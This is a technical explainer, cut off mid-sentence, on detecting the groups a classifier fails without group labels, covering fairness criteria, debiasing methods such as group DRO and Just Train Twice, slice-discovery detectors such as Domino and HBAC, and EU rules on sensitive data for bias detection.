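# Finding the groups a classifier fails without demographic labels, and using them for debiasing

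## Groups a classifier fails and the labels that would reveal them

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. It might decide whether an X-ray shows a collapsed lung or predict whether an applicant will repay a loan. Developers usually judge a classifier by its average accuracy, the share of test examples it gets right. But a classifier can have very high average accuracy and still fail badly on a small group of people or images. If someone has recorded who or what belongs to that group, developers can find the failure by counting errors. Often these labels don't exist, so researchers have built detectors, methods that propose underperforming groups or mark their likely members without using group labels.

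The usual teaching example is an image collection called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds, either forest or open water. The task is to tell waterbirds (gulls, pelicans, mallards) from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each class appears on its own habitat, which gives these counts:

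| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

Sagawa and colleagues then trained a standard image network on these 4,795 pictures in the ordinary way. It reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on the worst of the four groups. If that group is the waterbirds on land, which make up 1.2% of the data, getting 40% of them wrong lowers the average by only about half a percentage point. A program that looked only at the background would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95.0%, and wrong on the other 240.

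Average accuracy is also a poor indicator of whether a classifier is failing a group. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped the same training after one pass through the data, average accuracy slipped to 93.8%, while worst-group accuracy fell to 6.7%.

### Terms and measures

A group is a set of people or inputs that share a property, whether or not anyone has recorded that property. Benchmarks like Waterbirds usually define a group by a combination of class and attribute, such as waterbirds on land. Discrimination law more often defines it by the attribute alone, such as sex or ethnic origin.

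The background in Waterbirds is a spurious feature: it predicts the class in the training data but is not part of the task. The 240 training images where the background points to the wrong class are minority examples (some papers call them "bias-conflicting"). Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the classifier handles worst,

$$\min_{g}\ \Pr(\hat{Y}=Y \mid g),$$

where $Y$ is the true class, $\hat{Y}$ the classifier's answer and $g$ runs over the groups. An accuracy gap is the difference in accuracy between two groups, or between one group and everybody else.

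Where the classifier's answer decides something about a person, equal accuracy may not be what matters most. Write $\hat{Y}=1$ for the favourable decision and $A$ for a protected attribute with two values. Demographic parity requires the same rate of favourable decisions in both groups:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0)=\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1).$$

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections to demographic parity. A lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other, as long as the percentages match. And if the true outcome is more common in one group, demographic parity rules out even a perfect classifier. Waterbirds illustrates the second objection if the background is treated as the attribute. A waterbird appears in 85.2% of the training images with a water background and 1.6%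 of those with a land background, so a classifier that made no mistakes would violate demographic parity by more than 80 percentage points.

Hardt and colleagues propose equalized odds in its place. The classifier must have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in both groups:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=y)=\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=y),\quad y\in\{0,1\}.$$

A perfect classifier always satisfies equalized odds. A weaker version, equal opportunity, keeps only the condition for $y=1$, so that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one whatever their group. Checking either criterion requires the true outcome, so an agency that never learns whether its decisions were right can only check demographic parity.

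### Correcting a classifier when the labels exist

Ordinary training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimize the average loss, where the loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. Landbirds on land make up 73% of the Waterbirds images, so they dominate that average. The debiasing methods below all take group labels as input and change how much each group influences training.

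Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average with the worst group's loss:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{DRO}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_g$ is the average over the training examples of group $g$. In the algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues, every group carries a weight. At each step the algorithm draws an example and raises the weight of its group, by more if the loss is high. It then rescales the weights so that they add up to one, and adjusts $\theta$ in proportion to that group's weight. Effort drifts towards whichever group is doing badly at the moment.

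Group DRO may not help on its own. A large network can memorise its training set, and once the training loss is close to zero in every group, no group has a high loss left to reduce. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces used here for recognising blond hair, group DRO and ordinary training both ended at 41.1% worst-group accuracy. With a strong penalty on large parameters, which stops the network from memorising, group DRO reached 86.7% and ordinary training only 37.8%.

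Resampling is simpler. It draws training examples so that every group appears equally often. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, write the objective for $k$ groups as

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{resampling}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{g=1}^{k}\frac{1}{k}\,\mathbb{E}_{g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big],$$

which is a plain mean over groups where group DRO has a maximum. Each group gets a fixed share of the attention, however easy or hard it is. That is good enough on Waterbirds and CelebA. It failed on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs where the word "never" and its relatives give away the class: there, Sagawa and colleagues got 64.8% worst-group accuracy from resampling, 66.4% from ordinary training and 77.7% from group DRO. They suspect that resampling put too much emphasis on the rarest group at the expense of the others.

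A cruder variant discards data until every group is as small as the smallest. On Waterbirds that leaves 4 × 56 = 224 images, under 5% of the collection. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues still got 89.1% accuracy on the worst group this way in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021).

Last-layer retraining replaces only the last layer of a neural network, which weighs the features that earlier layers extract from an image to reach a decision. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, train a network in the ordinary way, discard the last layer, and fit a new one on a small set in which all groups are equally large. The method works because the network has already learned features of the bird during ordinary training. They trained one network on a version of Waterbirds with no minority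 examples. It scored 38.4% on the worst group of normal test images, and 94% once they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey.

These are the worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds from the three sets of experiments:

| Experiment | Method | Ordinary training | With group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | Resampling | 63.7% | 88.0% |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Group DRO | 63.7% | 91.4% |
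| Idrissi and colleagues | Subsampling | 85.5% | 89.1% |
| Idrissi and colleagues | Group DRO | 85.5% | 87.1% |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Last-layer retraining | 74.9% | 92.9% |

The methods lower average accuracy by a few points. Group DRO reduced it from 97.0% to 93.5% in the first experiment, and last-layer retraining reduced it from 98.1% to 94.2%. Worst-group accuracy under ordinary training varies by more than 20 points across papers, so group DRO appears to gain 28 points in one paper and less than 2 in another. A debiasing method's reported gain in worst-group accuracy therefore depends heavily on how well the researchers tuned the baseline.

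Tuning a method for worst-group accuracy also uses group labels. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 settings for each method and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set, a separate portion of data for choosing between models. When they chose by average accuracy instead, as one must without group labels, worst-group accuracy across four benchmarks fell by between 10 and 24 points, depending on the method. They concluded that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it. A method that needs no group labels in training may therefore still need them in validation, which is worth checking for every "label-free" result.

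Post-processing, the last family of methods, leaves the classifier unchanged and adjusts only the cut-off at which a score becomes a decision. If a bank lends to everyone above a certain credit score, it can achieve equal opportunity by setting a different cut-off for each group so that people who would repay get loans at the same rate in every group. Equalized odds is harder because each group's cut-off has to match two error rates at once, so Hardt and colleagues sometimes need to randomise between cut-offs. For a yes-or-no classifier, they draw a polygon for each group that contains every pair of false positive and true positive rates reachable by keeping, flipping or randomising the classifier's answers. Any point in both polygons satisfies equalized odds, and a small linear program finds the one with the lowest expected loss.

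Post-processing with group-specific cut-offs needs the group of every new applicant at decision time, whereas group DRO, resampling and last-layer retraining need group labels only during development. Deleting the attribute from the data does not solve the problem either because, as Hardt and colleagues point out, other features often predict it.

### Why the labels are missing

One reason is the cost of annotating the examples or asking the people concerned. In medicine, such information rarely reaches the public. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites a scoping review of AI-assisted medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved. Fewer than 4% of the devices came with information on race or ethnicity, fewer than 1% with socioeconomic information, and fewer than 19% with results by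 age group. Some manufacturers may hold data that they never published, but that hardly helps a hospital deciding whether to buy the device.

Privacy law is another reason. In the European Union, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the processing of "special categories" of personal data. These are data about health, sex life, sexual orientation, race or ethnicity, religious or philosophical beliefs, political views and trade union membership, as well as genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* that age and gender are not among them. A European auditor will therefore usually find it easier to compare men with women than one ethnic group with another.

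The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, contains an exception for bias detection. At first it covered only developers (which the Act calls "providers") of systems classed as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) widened it, with effect from 27 July 2026 according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The exception, now in a new Article 4a, also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and developers and users of all other AI systems and models, provided that the suspected bias is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The amending regulation describes bias detection as a substantial public interest, one of the grounds on which the GDPR permits the processing of special categories of personal data.

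The conditions are strict. According to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, an organisation may process special-category data for this purpose only where strictly necessary, and only if:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively;
- technical measures limit re-use of the data and protect it, for instance through pseudonyms;
- only authorised people have access, under documented controls;
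- no other party receives or accesses the data;
- the organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
- its records explain why it needed this data and why nothing else would serve.

The article permits the newly covered organisations to look for bias but does not require them to. Some of its conditions are also hard to reconcile with the methods above. The labels must be deleted after the bias is corrected, but some cut-offs depend on every future applicant's group. The ban on access by other parties seems, on its face, to exclude an external auditor. Under the condition about other data, it may become harder to argue that anyone needs sensitive labels as detectors get better at working without them.

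The GDPR may also change. Member states agreed their position on a separate package of data-law amendments in October 2026, but in mid-November the *Digitaler Omnibus* topic page of the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the GDPR changes as planned.

Sometimes, though, the label is missing because nobody thought of it, and then neither money nor a change in the law would help. The best-known case concerns pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by putting a tube called a chest drain between the ribs. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found that most of the pneumothorax X-rays in their data showed a drain, which meant a doctor had already found and treated the condition. The classifier did far worse on patients without drains, the ones who need it.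 *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) quotes AUCs for this effect on a public X-ray collection. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one. It was 0.87 overall, 0.94 with drains and 0.77 without.

Breakdowns by age, sex or race are not designed to catch that. Medical audits normally split their data by whatever attributes the records contain, and *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) similarly criticizes them for missing properties of the image signal that clinical logs leave out. Alloula and colleagues observe that researchers often choose their groups simply because those annotations are available.

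### Two uses for a detector, and five ways it can be wrong

A detector returns slices, which are subsets of the data on which the classifier may underperform, and either a person or a training algorithm can use them. For a human auditor, a slice is a suggestion about where to look. Holstege and colleagues, who audited a Dutch student-grant algorithm, call their work a starting point for assessment by human experts. A training algorithm can use the slices as pseudo-group labels, which a method such as group DRO treats as if they were true. Bissoto and colleagues tried this with slices of chest X-rays.

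A detector's output can be good enough to help a person identify a group but poor for debiasing. Suppose a detector flags 112 of the 1,113 waterbirds, and 42 of those are on land. Detector precision, the share of flagged examples that belong to the true group, is 42/112, or 37.5%. Detector recall, the share of the true group that the detector flags, is 42/56, or 75%. A person looking through the flagged images would see land behind more than a third of the birds, compared with 5% of waterbirds in general, and would probably work out that the group is waterbirds on land. If resampling uses the flagged birds as one of four groups, they receive a quarter of all draws. But most of them are on water, so waterbirds on land end up with just under 10% of the draws, compared with 25% if the labels were correct.

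A detector can go wrong in five ways:

1. It misses a group. The classifier fails on waterbirds on land, and no slice contains more of them than chance would put there. An auditor who receives a clean result has no way of telling this apart from a fair classifier.

2. It invents a group. A false group is a slice whose apparent underperformance disappears on fresh data. Take a classifier that is 97.3% accurate everywhere, with no weak group at all, and draw 1,000 random slices of 50 images. About two of them will show an accuracy of 88% or less by luck alone, and a detector that searches for the worst slice will find exactly those.

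3. It includes outsiders, which is low precision. The auditor sees a blurred picture, and a debiasing method spends part of its effort on examples that never needed help.

4. It leaves members out, which is low recall. The slice may look perfectly clear to a person, while the members outside it stay in the majority's pseudo-group and get the majority's treatment.

5. It finds a real gap but not its cause. Classifiers for pneumothorax perform differently on men and women. Olesen and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, compared the sexes on test images as they came, and found a clear difference (p < 0.001). They then balanced the test set so that chest drains were equally common in both sexes, and the difference was no longer significant (p > 0.1). The drains seem to account for much of the gap. Differences in case mix can mislead in a similar way, which is why the demographic audit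 in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) draws the same combination of findings and labels for every group. Mistaking the cause has a practical price. Before anyone had looked at the drains, as Alloula and colleagues recount, researchers had tried to close the sex gap by resampling men and women, and it hadn't worked.

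## Detectors that cluster examples by features and errors

Some detectors return slices for a person to inspect. A useful slice contains examples that resemble one another and on which the classifier does badly. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) turns this into two requirements. The average loss in a slice $S$ must exceed the overall average by more than a margin $\epsilon$,

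$$\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid S]>\mathbb{E}[\ell]+\epsilon,$$

and the slice should be as coherent as possible, so that a person can recognise what its members have in common. Without coherence the task would be trivial. Anyone can sort misclassified images into random piles, as *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) does for a baseline. Every pile then has an error rate of 100%, and none of them points to a group.

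These detectors usually run on validation data because deep networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, leaving few errors to find.

### Splitting a table step by step

Hierarchical Bias-Aware Clustering (HBAC) works on tabular data. Misztal-Radecka and Indurkhya published it in 2021 as a way to find users whom recommendation systems treat unfairly, and Holstege and colleagues adapted it for their audit of the Dutch student-grant algorithm.

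The user gives HBAC the table, a minimum cluster size and a bias metric, which is one number per person. The metric can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, which requires true labels. It can also be the decision itself, in which case HBAC looks for violations of demographic parity without using true labels. The Dutch auditors used the decision because true outcomes existed for only 3,179 students.

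The algorithm goes as follows:

1. Put everyone in a single cluster.
2. Among the clusters not yet tried, pick the one where the bias metric has the highest standard deviation.
3. Split it in two by the features, with k-means for numbers or k-modes for categories.
4. Keep the split if both parts reach the minimum size and at least one part has an average metric no lower than the parent's.
5. Go back to step 2, until the iterations or the untried clusters run out.

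K-means places two centres so that people lie as close as possible to the nearer one. K-modes does the same for categorical features. Its centres consist of the most common value of each feature in the cluster, and its distance is the number of features on which a person differs from the centre.

Here are twelve invented loan applicants, with a minimum cluster size of three:

| Applicant | Years in job | Years at address | Classifier wrong? |
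|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | yes |
| B | 1 | 2 | yes |
| C | 2 | 1 | yes |
| D | 1 | 5 | no |
| E | 2 | 5 | no |
| F | 2 | 6 | no |
| G | 8 | 8 | no |
| H | 8 | 9 | no |
| I | 9 | 8 | yes |
| J | 9 | 9 | no |
| K | 12 | 12 | no |
| L | 13 | 12 | no |

The first split separates A–F, with an error rate of 50%, from G–L, with 17%. The standard deviation of the metric is 0.50 in A–F and 0.37 in G–L, so HBAC tries to split A–F next. K-means divides it into A–C, where the classifier is always wrong, and D–F, where it is always right. HBAC then tries G–L, but K-means would separate only K and L, and two people are too few for a cluster, so G–L stays whole. A–C and D–F are too small to divide further. The worst slice is A–C, the applicants who are new to both their job and their address.

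The errors affect HBAC's clusters less than the method's name suggests. K-means doesn't use them. The condition on averages in step 4 never rejects a split, because the parent's average is a weighted mean of the two parts' averages and can't be higher than both. The errors therefore affect only the order in which HBAC tries to split the clusters, which matters only if the iterations run out early. In the example, HBAC would have found the same three clusters wherever the errors had fallen.

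Holstege and colleagues allowed 1,000 iterations, enough for splitting to continue until the minimum cluster size stopped it. The bias metric could therefore influence their clusters only through the minimum size. They tried minimum sizes of 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 people and kept the one that best separated the clusters, according to an index that compares variation between clusters with variation within them.

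Holstege and colleagues reserve 20% of the data to guard against false groups. They assign each reserved person to the cluster with the nearest centre, then test whether each cluster differs from everyone else. The more clusters they test, the stricter the threshold they use (a Bonferroni correction).

A minimum size of 5,000 also means that HBAC can't isolate a group of 4,000. Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *Mining the Minoria*, object to clustering in general on these grounds: it does badly on small groups because they contain too few examples to form a cluster. They look for a weighted combination of features along which the data has a long tail. For each combination they compute

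$$\text{skew}=\frac{3(\text{mean}-\text{median})}{\text{standard deviation}},$$

and if the skew is high and the classifier does badly in the tail, they pass the misclassified examples there to a human expert. In their toy example, a combination of height and salary among basketball players has a tail that consists mostly of women. A small group in the middle of the data would escape this search.

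### Searching combinations of recorded features

After HBAC finds clusters, someone still has to work out what the members of each one share. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) avoids that step with Slice Finder, which searches through descriptions of groups, or slices, such as "under 25 and renting". It can fit a decision tree that separates the misclassified examples from the rest, which gives slices that don't overlap. It can also search a lattice, starting from single conditions and adding one at a time, but those slices may overlap.

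The number of candidate groups grows quickly as conditions are combined. A table with 20 features of five values each has 100 single conditions, 4,750 pairs and 142,500 triples. Testing every triple at the 5% level would flag about 7,000 as failures by chance, even if the classifier were equally accurate on all of them. Slice Finder therefore controls for false discoveries.

A successor, *AutoSlicer* (2022), limits the search with a minimum slice size, a p-value threshold and a maximum number of conditions. It tests single conditions first, then extends the most promising slices in order of their p-values. It skips any candidate inside a slice it has already found significant, since the narrower slice would add little, and any candidate inside a slice that was too small.

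Each slice from such a search comes with a description, but the properties in it may not explain the errors. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) ran SliceLine, another detector of this family, on a language model's mistakes. One slice combined "long chain" with the absence of "late target" and had an error rate of 88%. Adding a third condition, the absence of "flat format", raised the rate to 95%. The paper warns that finding such a long conjunction through a search is not evidence that each property in it explains an error.

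No combination of columns can mention a chest drain that nobody recorded, although a slice may pick up features that go along with it.

### Clustering images by appearance and error

*Slicing Through Bias* describes the steps that most image detectors share. Because images, unlike tables, have no columns to search, the detectors first turn each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. They then cluster the embeddings, sometimes after shortening them, and rank the clusters by how badly the classifier does on them. The embedding is usually the output of the classifier's own second-to-last layer, which may leave out whatever the classifier learned to ignore.

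*DOMINO* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) takes its embeddings from an outside model such as CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. Domino compresses embeddings of more than about 256 numbers to 128 using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the embeddings vary most.

Domino then fits a mixture model. The model treats each image as a draw from one of $\bar{k}$ hidden slices $S_j$. A slice has a typical embedding with some spread around it (a normal distribution), a probability for each true class and a probability for each answer of the classifier. Fitting means choosing all of these to maximise

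$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{j=1}^{\bar{k}}P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat{y}_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma},$$

where $z_i$ is the embedding of image $i$, $y_i$ its true label and $\hat{y}_i$ the classifier's prediction. The method alternates between estimating which slice each image belongs to and updating the slices to fit their members.

The weight $\gamma$ sets how much labels and predictions count compared with appearance. At $\gamma=0$ both terms equal one, so Domino clusters by appearance alone, and the classifier may do no worse than average on the resulting slices, even if they are coherent. As $\gamma$ grows very large, appearance stops mattering and the slices become cells of the confusion matrix, the table of true classes against predicted ones. On Waterbirds, one such slice would hold every waterbird that the classifier mistook for a landbird.

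An example shows how strongly $\gamma$ acts. Suppose slice 1 fits an image's embedding 1,000 times better than slice 2, but slice 2 makes the image's label and prediction together twice as likely. If the slices are equally large, the odds favor slice 1 by 500 to 1 at $\gamma=1$. At $\gamma=10$, the value that Eyuboglu and colleagues use, the factor of two becomes $2^{10}=1{,}024$, and the odds slightly favor slice 2. They need a high weight because the embedding has up to 256 numbers, which can outweigh the label and prediction. Adding the loss to the embedding as one more number often failed, probably because the other numbers outweighed it. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* describes PlaneSpot, a detector that also adds one number to the embedding, the classifier's confidence, but gives it a separate weight.

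The mixture model does not favor slices with many errors over slices on which the classifier is always right. Domino therefore fits 25 slices and returns those with the largest gap between the proportions of predicted labels and true labels. This ranking would miss a slice containing 20 waterbirds classified as landbirds and 20 landbirds classified as waterbirds, because every prediction would be wrong but the proportions would match, making the gap zero. Domino makes such slices unlikely by starting each one from a single cell of the confusion matrix.

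Domino builds on Spotlight, an earlier detector that searches only for regions with a high loss. Spotlight can't distinguish false positives from false negatives, because both have a high loss, and it needs a minimum region size to keep it from selecting only a handful of images. GEORGE, another predecessor, compresses the embeddings and then clusters each class separately.

An auditor can use Domino without access to the classifier's internals, but needs its predictions, the true labels and a suitable embedding model. Eyuboglu and colleagues expected CLIP to represent X-rays poorly, so they trained other embedding models for these images, including one on 89,651 pairs of chest X-rays and radiologists' reports. They also warn that embeddings learned from web data may carry social biases, which could make some groups harder to find.

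A hospital that has just started to use a classifier may have no true labels for its new patients. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) adapts Domino to this case by removing the label term:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{j}P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(\hat{y}_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}.$$

The researchers fit the slices on validation images and then assign new images to them without using true labels. Bissoto and colleagues do the same on a collection with more than 22,000 test X-rays. Without true labels, the assignment can't take into account which predictions are wrong. If a landbird and a waterbird both stand on land and are both classified as "landbird", only their embeddings can separate them. If the embeddings mostly reflect the background, both images end up in the same slice, which then mixes errors with correct predictions. Measuring the classifier's accuracy on a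 slice still requires true labels for at least a sample of images.

### Putting slices into words and concepts

Clustering embeddings groups images without describing what the images in each group have in common. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that in medicine such groups may remain "clinically opaque", so its method ties the groups it finds to interpretable features.

Domino names its slices using CLIP's text encoder. It averages the embeddings in a slice, subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class, and picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the result. For photographs, it chooses from about 10,000 phrases. Without the subtraction, the best description of a slice of waterbirds would probably be "waterbird". But the phrase reflects how CLIP represents the images, which may have nothing to do with why the classifier failed.

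Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Discover and Mitigate Multiple Biased Subgroups in Image Classifiers*, address classes that contain several weak groups. In one of their datasets the class "aquatic mammals" consists of five kinds of animal. The classifier got 54.6% of the class right, but only 34% of the beavers and 37% of the whales. A detector that looks for one direction from right answers to wrong ones would lump beavers and whales together. Their method, DIM, extracts several directions with partial least squares. For each class it looks for unit vectors $w$ and $h$ that maximise

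$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w^{\top}x)(h^{\top}s)\big],$$

where $x$ is an image's CLIP embedding and $s$ lists signals from the classifier, such as the loss, the correctness of the answer and the raw class scores. The vector $w$ is the first direction. DIM subtracts what this direction explains from both $x$ and $s$ and repeats the search on the rest. Correctness alone would not be enough, because the first subtraction would use it up completely.

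DIM assigns each validation image to the direction on which it scores highest and treats the resulting slices with the lowest accuracy as biased. It describes these slices by retrieving matching captioned images from a large web collection and having a language model summarise the captions. The user must choose the number of directions in advance.

In Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, the words come from inside the classifier. Their method requires a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts concepts such as "medium size" or "lake background" and then derives the class from them. CB-SLICE looks only at misclassified validation images. It changes one concept at a time to see how far the predicted class moves, and keeps the concepts with the greatest effect. Then it clusters the images by their scores on those concepts, minimising

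$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{mixture}}+\lambda\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{true}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{predicted}}).$$

CB-SLICE's mixture term groups images with similar concept scores, while the other two terms favor slices whose images share the same true concepts and the same predicted concepts. To explain a slice, CB-SLICE changes concepts again and reports those that most affect whether an image belongs to the slice.

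This can separate failures caused by a wrong concept from failures in the final step, where the model predicts the class. In one Waterbirds slice, the model had wrongly judged landbirds as medium-sized. About 94% of the birds annotated as medium-sized are waterbirds, so this mistake pushed the model towards the wrong class. The background alone could not explain the slice, since the model classified about 80% of the landbirds on water correctly. In other slices, every reported concept is correct but the final step fails, typically because that combination of concepts is rare in training.

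CB-SLICE is demanding because someone must annotate the concepts. On Waterbirds, the annotations included the background, the attribute that defines the weak groups, so an auditor could have used them to count the errors for each background directly. CB-SLICE is mainly useful when there are too many annotated concepts to check every combination. Its results on benchmarks like Waterbirds provide little evidence of how well it finds groups that nobody has annotated.

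*GH-ESD*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, starts with written descriptions of possible failures. It is designed for models that locate objects in pictures, where a failure often depends on how things are related. The tags "bicycle" and "occluded", for example, don't record that a person is standing in front of the bicycle. GH-ESD has a language model suggest likely failures from a description of the task, and collects more suggestions from captions of the images. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, then rates how well each description fits every object, on a scale from 0 to 1.

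GH-ESD keeps a suggestion only if errors become more frequent as the rating rises. It considers objects rated above 0.5, fits a straight line within a sliding window of similar ratings, and requires the steepest slope to exceed 0.2. "Dumpsters that visually resemble trucks" passed, while the suggestion of very distant cars was rejected because it showed no consistent trend. In one test, GH-ESD produced 102 slices, while HiBug2, which combines tags, produced 3,666.

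The slope test looks lenient if the windows are short, because a single error can push the slope far above the threshold. For example, if five objects have ratings evenly spaced from 0.90 to 0.95 and the model gets only the highest-rated one wrong, the slope is 16. A stricter version in the same paper requires a strong and statistically significant rank correlation. Neither version can find a failure that no suggestion describes.

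### Errors against similarity

All these detectors have to balance errors against similarity. Giving errors more weight finds slices where the classifier does worse, but those slices are less coherent. Domino sets the balance with $\gamma$ and CB-SLICE with $\lambda$. HBAC leans towards similarity because it splits on features alone. In a search over recorded features, the maximum number of conditions sets a similar tradeoff, because a longer description can isolate a slice where the classifier does worse but is harder to understand.

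Without group labels, nobody can measure which setting is best. Eyuboglu and colleagues advise lowering $\gamma$ if the slices seem incoherent and raising it if the classifier does not underperform on them. This is reasonable for exploration, but trying more settings increases the chance of finding a false group.

The detectors also differ in what they require:

| Detector | True labels | Other requirements | Main settings |
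|---|---|---|---|
| HBAC | Only if the bias metric uses them | Recorded features | Minimum cluster size, number of iterations |
| AutoSlicer | Yes, to measure errors | Recorded features | Minimum slice size, p-value threshold, maximum number of conditions |
| Domino | Yes | Embedding model; one that also handles text for descriptions | Number of slices, $\gamma$ |
| Domino without labels | Only to measure performance | Embedding model | Number of slices, $\gamma$ |
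| DIM | Yes | CLIP, captioned images, language model | Number of directions per class |
| CB-SLICE | Yes | Concept bottleneck model, concept annotations | Number of slices, $\lambda$, number of concepts |
| GH-ESD | Yes, including object locations | Language model, vision-language model | Minimum rating, minimum slope, window size |

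## Detectors that mark examples during training

Some detectors mark individual training examples, and their output goes straight back into training, usually without anyone looking at it. HBAC, Domino and similar detectors instead return a few slices, and a person decides what to do with them.

### The spurious feature comes first

Most of these detectors assume that a network learns the spurious feature first if that feature is easier to learn than the task, so the examples it gets wrong early in training are probably minority examples. The Waterbirds network fits this pattern. It did much worse on its weakest group after one pass through the data than at the end of training.

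In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) tested the assumption on Colored MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which each digit has its own colour in nearly every image. A network trained to recognise the digits got only 50.3% right when colour and digit were no longer correlated, compared with 96.4% after training on data without the correlation. A network trained to recognise the colours instead, with the digit as the spurious feature, scored 99.97%, so the same correlation did practically no harm.

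The training curves differed too. When the task was to recognise digits, the loss on majority examples quickly dropped to almost zero, while the loss on minority examples rose before it began to fall. When the task was to recognise colours, the two curves were nearly the same. *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022) reports a similar asymmetry. A network trained to distinguish the sources of X-rays learned little about the patients' health condition, although the two were correlated.

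Early mistakes point to minority examples only when there is an easy shortcut. They also include examples that are hard for other reasons, such as a bird half hidden behind a branch.

### Just Train Twice

The simplest detector of this kind comes from Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*. It needs only the training examples and their class labels:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way for $T$ epochs (passes through the data).
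2. Put every training example that it misclassifies into an error set $E$.
3. Train a second network, counting each example in $E$ $\lambda$ times:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \lambda\sum_{(x,y)\in E}\ell(\theta;(x,y))+\sum_{(x,y)\notin E}\ell(\theta;(x,y)).$$

On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues settled on $T=60$ and $\lambda=100$. The error set had a recall of 87.5% for waterbirds on land and a precision of 19.1%, which works out at 49 of the 56 birds among roughly 257 flagged images. From the rates they give for the other groups, one can reconstruct what the second network sees:

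| Group | Training images | Flagged images (approx.) | Share of training, first round | Share of training, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 1% | 16% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 68 | 4% | 23% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 136 | 22% | 48% |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 | 73% | 13% |

The precision understates how well the detector finds minority examples, because it counts landbirds on water as mistakes. A detector that flagged all 240 minority examples and nothing else would have a precision of only 23.3%. Still, more than half of the flagged images are waterbirds on water, where the background suggests the correct class. Liu and colleagues suspect that these images are in the error set because waterbirds are the rarer class. They also found that the mix of groups in the error set matters more than the particular images, since replacing each flagged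 image with a random one from the same group barely changed the result.

When classes are imbalanced, a detector can end up finding mostly the rarer class. This happened on CivilComments, a collection of online comments in which the task is to recognise toxic ones, and the groups combine toxicity with the identities that a comment mentions. Toxic comments were about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data, whichever of the eight identities they mentioned. Non-toxic comments were rare in the error set for every identity, including those mentioning Black people, on which ordinary training reached only 74.6% accuracy.

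The number of epochs $T$ must be chosen carefully. If the first network trains too briefly, it learns too little for its errors to be informative, and if it trains too long, it memorises the training set and the error set is empty. Liu and colleagues trained it for 60 epochs on Waterbirds, with a very small learning rate and a heavy penalty on large parameters, but for only one epoch on CelebA. They chose $T$ and $\lambda$ by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels, and without those labels most of the method's benefit disappeared.

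### Making the first model more biased

Other detectors deliberately make the first model rely more heavily on the spurious feature. Nam and colleagues did this a year before Just Train Twice, by changing the first model's loss. The usual loss is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. They replace it with generalised cross-entropy (GCE):

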